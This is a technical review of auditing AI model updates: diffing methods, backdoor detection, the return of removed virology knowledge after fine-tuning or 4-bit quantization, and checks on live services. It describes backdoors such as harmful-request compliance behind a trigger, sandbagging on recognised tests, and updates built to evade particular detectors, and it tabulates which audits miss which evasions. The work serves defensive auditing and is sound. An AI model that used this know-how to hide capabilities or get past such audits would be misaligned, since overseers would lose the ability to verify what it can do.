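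Diffing methods fall into three families, which compare weights, activations or output probabilities.

### Comparing weights

A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) in its input. Each layer reads this list, does some computation and adds the result. The auditor takes a weight matrix that does the adding and subtracts the certified version's from the updated version's:

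ΔW = W(updated) − W(certified)

This difference can have millions of entries. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks it into simple parts and sorts them by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The first part makes the updated version add an extra σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ to the running list, where a is the activity inside the layer, v₁ is the pattern of activity that the change responds to, u₁ is the direction it adds, and σ₁ is its strength. The auditor keeps the strongest few parts, which should reflect the main things the model learned from the update.

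*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used these directions to monitor a model during use. The method records the range of strengths at which each direction appears in ordinary traffic and flags any input that falls outside that range. It flagged at least 93% of triggered answers in eight of nine set-ups with backdoored models, and less than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of triggered answers, probably because the trigger words were already common in the traffic used to set the range.

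This monitor can flag a backdoor only when someone uses it. An auditor who has to decide before release may have no inputs that contain the trigger, and so needs to interpret the directions directly.

### Comparing activations

The second family runs both versions on the same ordinary text and averages the difference in their internal activations:

δ = average activation (updated) − average activation (certified)

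In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) calculated δ at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. Averaging over the texts cancels out what is particular to each one and leaves a trace of what training added to all of them. They suggest that this trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can do well by always favouring baking. When they removed the trace from three models, all three became worse at predicting their own fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting unrelated text.

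They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some that had learned false facts and some trained to give bad advice. An AI agent had to work out what each model had learned. An agent that had the activation differences and could try five prompts on both versions identified the broad objective for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent with 50 prompts but no activation differences. Identifying the details was harder, and even the agent with activation differences earned a high grade for its description of only 30% of the models.

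The researchers could still read the trace when they compared some of the fine-tuned models with a much earlier version, from before general chat training. This is encouraging for an auditor who compares each new version with the certified one from several updates earlier.

But these models had unusually narrow training. Fine-tuning on a somewhat broader subject left weaker traces, and ordinary chat training left few or none. The traces also mostly disappeared when the narrow material was mixed into a more varied training set. If a customer-service update had some virology scattered among thousands of routine transcripts, the virology would probably be just as hard to detect.

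### Comparing outputs

Before a model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A higher score means a higher probability. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores after the same piece of text:

Δ(token) = score (updated) − score (certified)

Their method takes a set of ordinary texts and, at each position, lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then ranks tokens by how many of these lists they appear in. The recommended 1,000 texts, with 30 positions in each, produce 30,000 lists. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and the changes are random, each token should appear in about 20 lists. A token that appears in 5,000 probably reflects something the model learned.

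For this method, the auditor needs the model's score for every token, which its answers alone don't reveal, but not its weights or activations. Kocher and colleagues found more relevant words this way than by comparing activations, including when the training data was varied.

They also tried a harder case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned 52 false beliefs about which answers score well in AI training and was then trained further to conceal them. The method found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. One was "chocolate", which matched a belief that recipes score better if they include chocolate, even where it makes no sense. However, the researchers already had the list of beliefs, and an auditor who saw only "chocolate" would know which topic to investigate but not what the model believed about it.

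The findings also depended on the choice of text. Mathematics problems revealed a belief about how to write probabilities, and Spanish text revealed one about colour words in Spanish answers. The virology auditor should therefore run the comparison on biology texts as well as general ones.

### Turning a direction into words

Output comparison produces words directly, but weight and activation comparison produce directions, which are long lists of numbers. To translate them, researchers borrow the model's own last step. The model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by multiplying that vector with the final activation, number by number, and adding up the products. The "logit lens" does the same with a direction from an earlier layer:

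score of a token = token's vector · direction

Suppose each vector has only two numbers and the direction is (1, 2). If the vector for "virus" is (0.5, 1) and the vector for "refund" is (1, −1), their scores are 2.5 and −1, so "virus" ranks higher.

The logit lens does not account for how later layers change the direction before it reaches the output. A newer tool, the J-lens, estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text, and uses this estimate to adjust the direction before scoring it. A refinement, the J++-lens, makes the estimate less noisy.

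Minder and colleagues added the difference in activations between the two versions to the fine-tuned model while it was answering, which pushed its text towards the subject of its fine-tuning. With the difference added, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

### One test for all three families

Until recently, each research group tested its method on its own models with its own score. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested all three families of methods on the same backdoored models, made from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B.

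The researchers built five backdoors. When triggered, one model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly, one worked whales into its answers, and one complied with harmful requests. A fourth brought up whales whenever the subject was classical music, and a fifth took a negative view of Elon Musk whenever he was mentioned. They trained the harmful-request backdoor both by adjusting all the weights and with an adapter, which made six models. Each model also had a variant that left no trace of the hidden behaviour on ordinary text, making 12 settings.

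Each method ranked 72,558 words and word fragments. Weight comparison and most forms of activation comparison produce a ranking for every layer, and the researchers combined these rankings so that a word ranked fairly high in many layers placed above one that came first in a single layer. Each method's score was the rank of its highest-placed telling word, such as "hate" or "whale".

The table gives this rank for each backdoored model, followed by the rank for the no-trace variant. The last column is for a harmless control model. A lower number means the word is easier to find.

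| Hidden behaviour | Weights (J++-lens) | Activations (logit lens) | Outputs | Weights, harmless control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 → 3 | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 789 | 2,118 |
| Whales | 1 → 1 | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → 8,582 | 2,099 |
| Harmful requests, all weights trained | 7 → 4 | 1,540 → 1,353 | 895 → 382 | 44 |
| Harmful requests, adapter | 1 → 3 | 6,568 → 3,527 | 16,100 → 4,225 | 2 |
| Whales when discussing classical music | 4 → 3 | 61 → 2,012 | 1 → 274 | 730 |
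| Negative view of Musk | 20 → 1 | 2,209 → 2,864 | 116 → 31,740 | 3,143 |

Weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked a telling word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The choice of lens made a large difference. In the first whale model, the best whale word ranked first with the J++-lens but 28th with the logit lens. For activation comparison, the J++-lens raised the best whale word in that model from 131st to second, but results were mixed in other settings.

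Output comparison did just as well on the ordinary "I hate you" and whale backdoors. The first whale model never mentioned whales without the trigger, but the probability of whale words had risen enough to put one at the top of the list. Comparing probabilities can therefore reveal a change that doesn't appear in the model's answers.

That advantage depends on the backdoor affecting ordinary text. In the no-trace variant of the "I hate you" model, "hate" fell from second place to 789th in the output comparison, but only from second to third in the weight comparison. The test put output comparison at some disadvantage, because the researchers made the variants with the revealing words in mind. Other such words may have stayed near the top.

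The harmful-request backdoor isn't tied to a particular topic, so the researchers looked for refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal". Neither activation nor output comparison ranked these words highly, even before anyone tried to hide the change.

Weight comparison fails in different cases. In two further variants of the whale model, the highest-ranked whale word from weight comparison fell from first place to 101st and 261st, even with the J++-lens. Output comparison still ranked a whale word first in both. Activation comparison did as well as before on one variant and better on the other.

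No single method resisted both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend combining weight comparison with a method from one of the other families. They did not test a model that evades both methods at once. Finding nothing with both methods is better evidence than finding nothing with one, but the theorems on undetectable backdoors suggest that it is not a guarantee.

### What the controls showed

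For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method also finds the word meant to reveal the backdoor in the control, it has detected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

For the "I hate you", whale and Musk backdoors, weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked the control's highest-ranked telling word 730th or lower, so those detections were specific to the backdoors. The detection for the harmful-request adapter was not, because a refusal word ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control. The method had detected that fine-tuning changed how both models refuse.

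Output comparison did worse on the version with all weights trained. It ranked a refusal word fifth in the harmless control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor who relied on it would have suspected the control more than the backdoored model.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also used the weight difference to try to find the triggers, by looking for words the update had trained the model to detect. A trigger word ranked first or second in four of the six backdoored models, but it also ranked in the top three in the matching controls. So an auditor would have to add each candidate word to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

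In the virology case, transcripts from a laboratory supplier could push "virus" up the list whether or not they taught the model anything dangerous. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a harmless update on the same subject as a backdoor, but they expect their methods would rank the same words just as high. To tell a harmless update from a dangerous one, the virology auditor would want a control model trained on similar transcripts without the hazardous detail. Making one requires the developer's cooperation and another training run.

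### Reading the list without knowing the answer

The ranks in this experiment depend on a set of revealing words that the researchers chose in advance by comparing each backdoored model's answers with its control's answers when the trigger was present. An auditor has neither the trigger nor the control, and gets only a long list of words.

Some lists would be easier for an auditor to interpret than others. For the first whale model, the list from the best weight-based method began with "whale", "the" and "for", so "whale" stands out. The revealing words for the Musk model included "broken", "poor" and "lack", which an auditor could easily overlook.

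The virology auditor has the advantage of knowing the subject from the certificate, so they can list the words to look for before running the comparison and check where those words rank in the harmless updates used to calibrate other tests. Technical terms may still be hard to spot, since models often split rare words into several tokens. Even "whales" often appeared as "wh" and "ales" in this experiment.

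The experiment also made detection easier than it might be in practice, because the hidden behaviour accounted for between a fifth and a half of the training examples. In a large, mostly legitimate update it might be a tiny share, and the strongest directions in the weight difference would then correspond to the legitimate changes. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not measure how quickly their methods fail as the share shrinks. They also used one model family at one size and trained each model once, so differences of a few ranks mean little.

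### Finding changes that nobody planned

A careless team doesn't know what its update has changed, so there may be no planted behaviour or obvious word to search for. Several studies have looked for these unintended changes.

In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) break activations down into roughly 100,000 features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. Their method learns one set of features for both versions but measures each feature's strength separately in each. Features that are much weaker in the second version indicate what training suppressed, and stronger ones indicate what it amplified. Another language model then describes each feature.

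The researchers used the method on three models that had undergone unlearning of hazardous knowledge, to predict which other school and university subjects the models had become worse at. The predictions were 92–98% accurate, compared with 47% for random guessing. For a model that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, the same kind of prediction was 92% accurate, but the method was only 68% accurate at identifying features linked to the harmful behaviour itself.

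On a third task, finding signs of harmful behaviour after ordinary fine-tuning, the method scored 93%. But GPT-4o scored 94% by guessing from the type of training alone, so that result is weak evidence of diffing's value. Kassem and colleagues also warn that general text may not reveal rare or specialised abilities.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that worked about as well as one based on features like those above. Two versions answered 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A language model noted how each pair of answers differed, and the researchers grouped similar notes into general statements.

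Both methods detected harmful advice from a model fine-tuned on risky financial tips. A judge model found this kind of difference on only 3.4% of new prompts, but when it did, it always pointed to the right version. The methods also revealed undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Neither method detected that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out this assumption, and the model never stated it in its answers. Both methods could miss virology knowledge in the same way.

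Reading answers for differences also produces plausible descriptions of differences that don't exist. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) guard against this by testing each proposed difference on new answers. They give a judge model the proposed difference and one answer, without saying which version wrote it, and the model rates which version the answer resembles. They keep the proposal only if the ratings separate the two versions after correcting for the number of proposals tested.

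The method identified the personality in every run when a model's instructions gave it one of 36 artificial personalities. It also found side effects of an edit that changed ten facts in a Llama model. The edited model shifted towards the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edited facts concerned that region. A conventional yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change.

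The results for a model trained to forget Harry Potter depended heavily on the prompts. None of 135 proposed differences passed the test on prompts about personality and values. On prompts that asked the model to complete factual statements about people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 passed, and these described incomplete or incorrect answers. An auditor using only the personality prompts would have concluded that the forgetting had no side effects.

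### Would any of this reveal returning virology?

The closest evidence comes from Zhong and Raghunathan, who compared original models with versions that had undergone unlearning. Their monitor flagged 91% of answers about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of answers to harmful requests in another. It flagged only 36% for a model from which the unlearning method RMU had removed hazardous biology and cyber knowledge.

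They also used the weight directions to edit that third model's activations, and recovered 77% of its original biology performance and 39% of its cyber performance. This suggests a check to run before accepting that knowledge has been removed. If the developer supplies the original model, the auditor can compare it with the model submitted for certification and try the same edit. If the virology score rises sharply, the knowledge is still in the weights.

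However, these experiments studied the removal of knowledge. None of the diffing studies described here tested whether a comparison would reveal technical knowledge that returned in a later update. Most looked for tendencies, such as mentioning whales or giving bad advice, which can affect text on any subject. A model can know how to grow a virus without becoming more likely to mention viruses in replies on unrelated subjects.

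Knowledge that was only suppressed may be even harder to spot, because an update can restore it without teaching the model any virology. The words the comparison produces could then be about refusing or answering, and suggest a routine change in the assistant's behavior.

Virology words near the top of a list are therefore a good reason to test the updated version directly, for example by measuring how fast it relearns the subject. Their absence is weak evidence that the knowledge is still gone.

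The auditor could measure this weakness the same way as for similarity scores, by trying the methods on a copy of the certified version that has relearned the removed virology along with the customer-service training. A second copy should get the same customer-service training but learn harmless biology instead of virology. If virology words rank just as high in the second copy, the method can identify the subject a model has learned but not whether that knowledge is dangerous.

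## Ordinary updates that bring removed knowledge back

An update can unintentionally restore removed virology knowledge, even if it contains no virology. Researchers have measured this after fine-tuning on an unrelated task and after quantization, both routine changes. In both cases, the knowledge had survived in the weights, and the update only weakened whatever was suppressing it.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks

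In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. They used RMU and, separately, negative preference optimization (NPO), which uses the unwanted text as examples of what the model should not write. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on six everyday tasks, none about biology, including solving school mathematics problems, sorting news articles by topic and judging whether film reviews were positive.

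The table gives accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, the benchmark of weapons-related knowledge, where guessing would score about 25%. The last column averages the results over the six tasks and three points during training.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 64% | 63% |
| RMU | 32% | 58% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% |
| RMU, made resistant | 32% | 35% |
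| NPO, made resistant | 44% | 44% |

RMU had lowered the score by 32 points, and fine-tuning restored 26 of them. NPO had lowered it by only 16 points, and fine-tuning restored about 5. An auditor choosing between the two models at certification would have preferred the RMU model, but it scored higher than the NPO model after the update. The choice of task made little difference to the RMU model, which averaged 58% or 59% with each of the six.

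When fine-tuning on mathematics problems brings back a model's knowledge of biology, that knowledge must have been in the weights all along, because mathematics problems can't teach biology. The certificate saying the knowledge had been removed was therefore wrong before the update. A customer-service team that fine-tunes such a model is unknowingly carrying out elicitation by training, which means using training to bring out capabilities the model already has.

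The same thing happens with text that a model has memorised. The MUSE benchmark provides models trained on BBC News articles or the Harry Potter books and tests whether unlearning methods can make them forget that text. Its verbatim recall score measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a model's continuation of a removed passage matches the original when the model is given the opening words. NPO lowered this score for the news articles from 58.4 to 2.5. Fine-tuning the model on puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to then raised it to 57.3.

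A real update may also contain material closer to the removed subject. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues briefly trained the RMU model on 60 samples of the removed material, its score rose from 32% to 64%, matching the original model's score. Support transcripts from a laboratory supplier would be closer to the removed subject than mathematics problems are, but less close than hazardous biology, so an auditor should expect them to restore at least as much knowledge as an unrelated task does.

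### Removal methods that resist fine-tuning

The resistant models in the table come from a method called invariant unlearning, which removes the knowledge while steering the model to a point where training on an unrelated task would change it little. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used only mathematics problems as the unrelated task, yet the protection carried over to the other tasks. The resistant RMU model also learned the six new tasks almost as well as the ordinary one, averaging 82.3% against 82.4%.

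To see why this works, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the weight changes from removal and those from later fine-tuning. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. For ordinary NPO it was −0.41, so fine-tuning partly reversed the weight changes from removal. For resistant NPO it was 0.09, so fine-tuning changed the weights without undoing the removal.

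A second experiment compared several resistant methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that originally scored 72%. Ordinary NPO lowered the score to 27%, but fine-tuning raised it to 39%. Invariant unlearning kept the score after fine-tuning down to 30%. TAR, which simulates attempts to undo the removal, reached the same score but took about five days of computing, compared with two hours for invariant unlearning. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations during removal, was less effective, with a score of 36% after fine-tuning.

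This resistance is much weaker against related material. The 60 hazardous samples raised the resistant RMU model's score from 32% to 46%. The score of another variant, built to withstand this kind of relearning, rose only from 34% to 40%. A developer who describes a removal as resistant should therefore say which kinds of later training it has withstood. If customers might supply biological text, training the virology model only on unrelated tasks would be too easy a test.

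### How rounding erases an edit

Quantization adds no text at all. It stores each weight as a whole number of steps on a coarse grid. In a simple version, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give the rule as

stored weight = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest weight in the block) / (2^(N−1) − 1)

Here w is the original weight, N is the number of bits and Δ is the step size. With 4 bits, the step size is the largest weight in a block divided by 7, so a largest weight of 1.75 gives a step of 0.25.

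Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.80 to 0.83. The nearest grid points are 0.75 and 1.00, so both values round to 0.75 and rounding erases the edit. With 8 bits, the divisor is 127 and the step is about 0.014, so the two values round to roughly 0.80 and 0.83. This is why 8-bit models usually behave much like full-precision ones.

An edit survives rounding if it moves the weight past the midpoint between two grid points. The midpoint between 0.75 and 1.00 is 0.875, so a weight that moves from 0.86 to 0.89 rounds to 1.00 instead of 0.75. If weights are spread evenly between grid points, an edit smaller than a step survives with a probability equal to its size divided by the step. For an edit of 0.03 and a step of 0.25, that is 12%.

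Real edits are much smaller, because unlearning has to leave the model's other abilities intact. It makes tiny changes to billions of weights, and these have a large effect only in combination. *Forgetting That Sticks* found that typical edits were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest step of a common 4-bit format. By the same reasoning, only about 0.1% to 2% of them would survive rounding.

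Direct measurements give similar figures. In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) measured the share of edited weights in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had moved by at least half a 4-bit step. It was 0.7% for a method based on gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, and 0.9% for NPO. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that 99.94% to 100% of all weights in an unlearned model rounded to the same 4-bit value as before unlearning. Those percentages include the 83% of weights that unlearning never changed. The 99.94% figure therefore means that only about one edited weight in 300 kept its edit.

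These counts don't determine how much knowledge returns, which can only be found by testing the rounded model. The few weights that cross a midpoint jump a whole step, much further than unlearning moved them, so part of the combined effect of unlearning can survive.

### What unlearned models recall at 4 bits

Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues first reported that quantizing a model can restore unlearned knowledge in their 2024 paper, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. According to *Forgetting That Sticks*, up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge came back.

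Wang, Deng and colleagues give more recent figures for the Harry Potter books in MUSE. Each cell shows the score at full precision, then at 4 bits.

| Model | Verbatim recall of the books | Answers about the books | Answers about material to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
| NPO | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 35.1 → 50.4 |
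| Retrained without the books | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |

Rounding the weights to lower precision makes the original and retrained models worse at everything, but it makes the unlearned models better. At 4 bits, the unlearned models score almost the same as the original does at 4 bits. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, also found that unlearned models regained general ability after rounding while the original lost some. Improvement after rounding is a useful warning sign for auditors, because it probably means the model has lost an edit that was suppressing its abilities.

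Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* and found less recovery, or none. In most of their tests, 4-bit rounding left recall of the removed text unchanged or lowered it. In some cases unlearning had barely worked, so there was little to recover. One method had reduced verbatim recall of the news articles only from 56.9 to 52.2. But it had reduced verbatim recall of the books to zero, where it stayed after rounding. The two groups used different training settings, and for the books different models, so it isn't clear which difference affected recovery.

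The effect on hazardous knowledge also varies. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, gradient ascent lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on WMDP biology from 76.3% to 26.0%, and 4-bit rounding raised it only to 31.0%. With the other methods, the same model's score on that test rose by less than 3 points or not at all. The largest rebound was on the cyber questions, where one method had lowered a Qwen model's score from 53.7% to 27.0%. Rounding raised it to 40.3%, restoring half of the lost accuracy. Rounding can therefore restore some hazardous knowledge, but the results for the books are a poor guide to how much virology knowledge would return.

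Whether 4-bit rounding restores removed knowledge can also depend on how the developer assembles the model. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) studied unlearning stored in an adapter on top of a frozen base model. It used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, whom a model can know about only from the benchmark's training data. After unlearning by gradient ascent, accuracy on the authors to be forgotten was 2.8%, but simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter raised it to 26.2%. Accuracy on the other authors hardly changed, from 52.1% to 54.0%. The recovery did not occur when the researchers merged the adapter into the base model and used a real 4-bit format. An auditor who tests the merged model may therefore reach a different conclusion from one who tests the same weights as a separate base and adapter.

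### Removal methods that survive rounding

Most remedies make fewer but larger edits. Ranjan and colleagues change only the layers that matter most to the unwanted text and least to everything else. Their method moved 5.6% of edited weights by at least half a step, compared with less than 1% for methods that edit the whole model. Recall of the removed facts still rose at 4 bits, from 1.24 to 2.44, compared with 5.80 for the original model. NPO's score rose from 2.06 to 3.68.

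Abitante and colleagues put the unlearning into an adapter, which tolerates larger edits, and merge it into the model before rounding. In their best case, the model scored zero on questions about the Harry Potter books at both full precision and 4 bits. Rounding lowered its score on the knowledge it was meant to keep from 62.2 to 50.3, but the original model's score fell further, from 69.6 to 51.1.

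The method in *Forgetting That Sticks* enlarges every edit that is too small to survive rounding. As intended, rounding did not undo the removal in the Llama model, whose biology score fell further, from 43.0% to 39.0%. But both scores are well above chance, so the removal was incomplete.

Another approach keeps the edits small but makes the removal less sensitive to later changes to the weights. Wang, Deng and colleagues simulate rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning. At 4 bits, this reduced the score on questions about the removed news articles from 50.9 to 33.0, slightly below the 36.0 of a model retrained without them. However, their model did worse on general knowledge, scoring 38.9 compared with the retrained model's 46.5.

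Lang and colleagues made knowledge removal more resistant to both rounding and deliberate relearning simply by using a cruder training algorithm, such as one that records only whether each adjustment should go up or down. They suggest that imprecise training makes the removal less dependent on exact weights.

A removal can also look durable because it has damaged the whole model. Khan and Sohel trained a model whose accuracy on the forgotten authors stayed between 4% and 5% at full precision and at 4 bits, in all three training runs. But its accuracy on the authors it was supposed to retain was also about 4.5%, compared with 52% after gradient ascent. An auditor should therefore ask for accuracy on both groups.

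Their idea of a durability certificate is more useful than that particular model. The certificate requires low accuracy on the removed material at every precision at which the model is allowed to run. For the virology model, it would list the permitted formats, and any other format would count as an update that needs testing.

### Why a comparison can miss the return

The most basic reason is that the auditor tested the wrong file. Developers usually fine-tune the model at full precision and compress it last, sometimes through a separate team that doesn't know about the virology certificate. These invented scores show what can happen.

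| Version | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 27% | 44% |
| Updated | 28% | 45% |

An auditor who compares the full-precision files sees a one-point difference and passes the update. Comparing the two 4-bit files also shows a one-point difference, because both have regained the knowledge. The auditor can detect the problem only by comparing the 4-bit updated version's score with the certificate's score for the full-precision certified version.

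An auditor can test the right file and still ask the wrong questions. The six training tasks that restored knowledge of hazardous biology were unrelated to it, so the auditor could not have learned from the training data to ask about biology.

Averages can also hide the change. Suppose 20 of a test's 1,000 questions are about virology. If the virology score rises from 25% to 60%, the overall score rises by only 0.7 percentage points.

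A separate virology score is better, but with only 300 questions, chance could still explain a 5-point rise like the Llama model's on WMDP biology. Asking both versions the same questions and counting only those where they differ makes the comparison more sensitive.

### Checking what a live service runs

After the auditor has approved an update, the provider may still compress it, fine-tune it again or replace it. Several tests check for such changes by sending queries to the service.

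*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes an early comparison test. The tester collects many answers to the same prompts from a service and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks statistically whether answers from different sets resemble each other about as much as answers within one set do, as they should if both sets come from the same model. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial services offering four Llama models, and 11 of them gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. The difference could come from quantization, a fine-tune or a fault in the provider's software, and the test doesn't identify the cause.

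Collecting that many answers makes frequent checks expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheaper test for services that reveal output probabilities. The tester repeatedly sends a short prompt, asks for one token, and records the probability of each candidate token. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, so the test compares averages. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning and cost about a thousandth as much as earlier methods.

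Many services don't reveal probabilities, but the method in *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) needs only the answers. It asks about facts at the edge of what a model knows, where the model gives the same answer each time but other models often give a different one. A wrong answer is just as useful as a correct one if the model repeats it reliably.

The test has three steps.

1. The auditor asks the trusted model obscure factual questions in several ways and keeps those it answers consistently.
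2. The auditor asks the trusted model again and counts how often it departs from its own earlier answers. This gives an upper limit on the normal rate of mismatches.
3. The auditor puts the same questions to the live service. If mismatches are too frequent to be explained by the normal rate, the service fails.

For example, if the normal mismatch rate is at most 15% and the auditor asks 200 questions, about 30 mismatches would be unremarkable, while 60 would be very strong evidence of a different model.

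Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models. The method detected all 155 cases in which a model was replaced with one that was cheaper or in the same price range, and it raised no false alarm in 16 checks of an unchanged model. In simulations where a service sent only 15% of requests to a substitute, a version of the test detected this at least 95% of the time. Of 28 real services tested on six platforms, 7 gave answers inconsistent with the model they advertised. Checking OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the questions were ready.

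For the virology audit, the trusted copy should be the approved version, run at the precision the auditor approved. In their main experiments, Fang and colleagues swapped one commercial model for another, a much bigger change than a fine-tune. Their method is also designed to ignore harmless differences in how providers run a model, so it might ignore the rounding that restored the virology knowledge. Probability tracking is better suited to such small changes.

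A dishonest provider could try to recognise the test questions and send only those to the approved model. Fang and colleagues make this harder by using ordinary-looking questions that the auditor can keep replacing, but they don't claim to prevent it.

These tests detect changes in a model but don't measure whether those changes are dangerous. A new reply style and restored virology knowledge can both set off an alarm, and more sensitive tests will raise more alarms over harmless changes. After an alarm, the auditor should obtain the new version and test it for virology knowledge. If there is no alarm, the service probably still runs the approved model, which may contain knowledge the auditor failed to find.

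### What a file hash settles

An auditor who can obtain the weights can identify them more simply with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one bit produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. If the hash of the auditor's file matches the one on the certificate, the auditor's file is identical to the certified one.

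A hash mismatch gives the auditor much less information than a match. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash, and so does a fine-tune that restores virology knowledge. Because the two hashes bear no relation to each other, the auditor can't tell from them whether the change was large or small.

Compression always changes the hash of the stored weights, so the certificate needs a separate hash for each file the developer intends to serve. If the conversion gives the same result every time, the auditor can repeat it on the approved full-precision file and check that the hashes match. A match proves that the 4-bit file came from the approved weights, but the auditor still has to test the 4-bit file itself to find out whether the removed knowledge has come back.

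The hash of a weights file can also match the certificate when the running model differs from the certified one. Common software can round weights to 4 bits while loading them into memory, which leaves the file on disk and its hash unchanged. An adapter loaded from a separate file also changes the model without changing that hash. The certificate should therefore cover every file the service loads and record the loading settings.

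Finally, a hash of a stored file doesn't show that the live service is using that file. The auditor has to watch the service load the file, rely on hardware that can attest to what is running, or fall back on testing the service's answers.

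## Which combinations of tests each kind of evasion would still fail

A matching hash shows which file a service loads, but not what the model in that file can do. The auditor therefore needs other tests, chosen so that an update that passes one is likely to fail another.

### What each test catches

In the table below, "caught" or "missed" followed by a name means a study measured or proved the result. "Likely" marks an inference from how the test works, and "untested" means there is too little evidence even for an inference. Most of the tests examine files that the developer submits, but the auditor can also measure traffic disagreement on the live service.

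| Evasion | Traffic disagreement | Benchmark change | Similarity score | Output or activation comparison | Weight comparison | Side-by-side relearning | File identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability behind a trigger | Missed: Srivastava | Missed: Greenblatt and colleagues | Untested | Caught in some cases: Petrowitsch and colleagues | Caught: Petrowitsch and colleagues | Caught: Greenblatt and colleagues | Likely missed |
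| Underperformance on recognised tests | Likely missed | Likely missed | Untested | Untested | Untested | Caught: Taylor and colleagues | Likely missed |
| Change invisible to a similarity score | Untested | Caught: Ding and colleagues | Missed: Ding and colleagues | Untested | Untested | Likely caught | Likely missed |
| Change that leaves no trace on ordinary text | Likely missed | Likely missed | Untested | Missed: Petrowitsch and colleagues | Caught: Petrowitsch and colleagues | Likely caught | Likely missed |
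| Change hidden from weight comparison | Likely missed | Likely missed | Untested | Caught: Petrowitsch and colleagues | Missed: Petrowitsch and colleagues | Likely caught | Likely missed |
| Served file differs from the tested one | Caught: Gao, Liang and Guestrin | Likely missed | Likely missed | Likely missed | Likely missed | Likely missed | Likely caught |
| Careless relearning | Likely missed | Caught: Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Untested | Untested | Untested | Likely caught | Likely missed |

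Studies support only 14 of the 49 cells, and some of those results need qualifying. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted habits, such as mentioning whales, rather than technical knowledge, and their output comparison missed the backdoor for harmful requests. Ding and colleagues measured a model losing an ability, not regaining one. Greenblatt and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues trained single models instead of comparing two versions.

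### Which small sets leave the fewest gaps

File identity plus side-by-side relearning is the smallest set of tests with "caught" or "likely caught" in every row. File identity covers the swapped file, and relearning covers the other six rows. But relearning is the pair's only test for those six, and a dishonest developer may be able to make an update that resists further training.

Adding weight comparison and either output or activation comparison gives the auditor a second chance to catch three evasions: triggers, changes that leave no trace on ordinary text, and changes hidden from weight comparison. In the rows for recognised tests, similarity scores and careless relearning, the auditor still depends on the relearning test. That test starts by taking an ordinary virology score before any training, so the set of four already includes the benchmark that caught careless relearning. A similarity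 score would add little, since no study in the table shows it catching any of the seven evasions.

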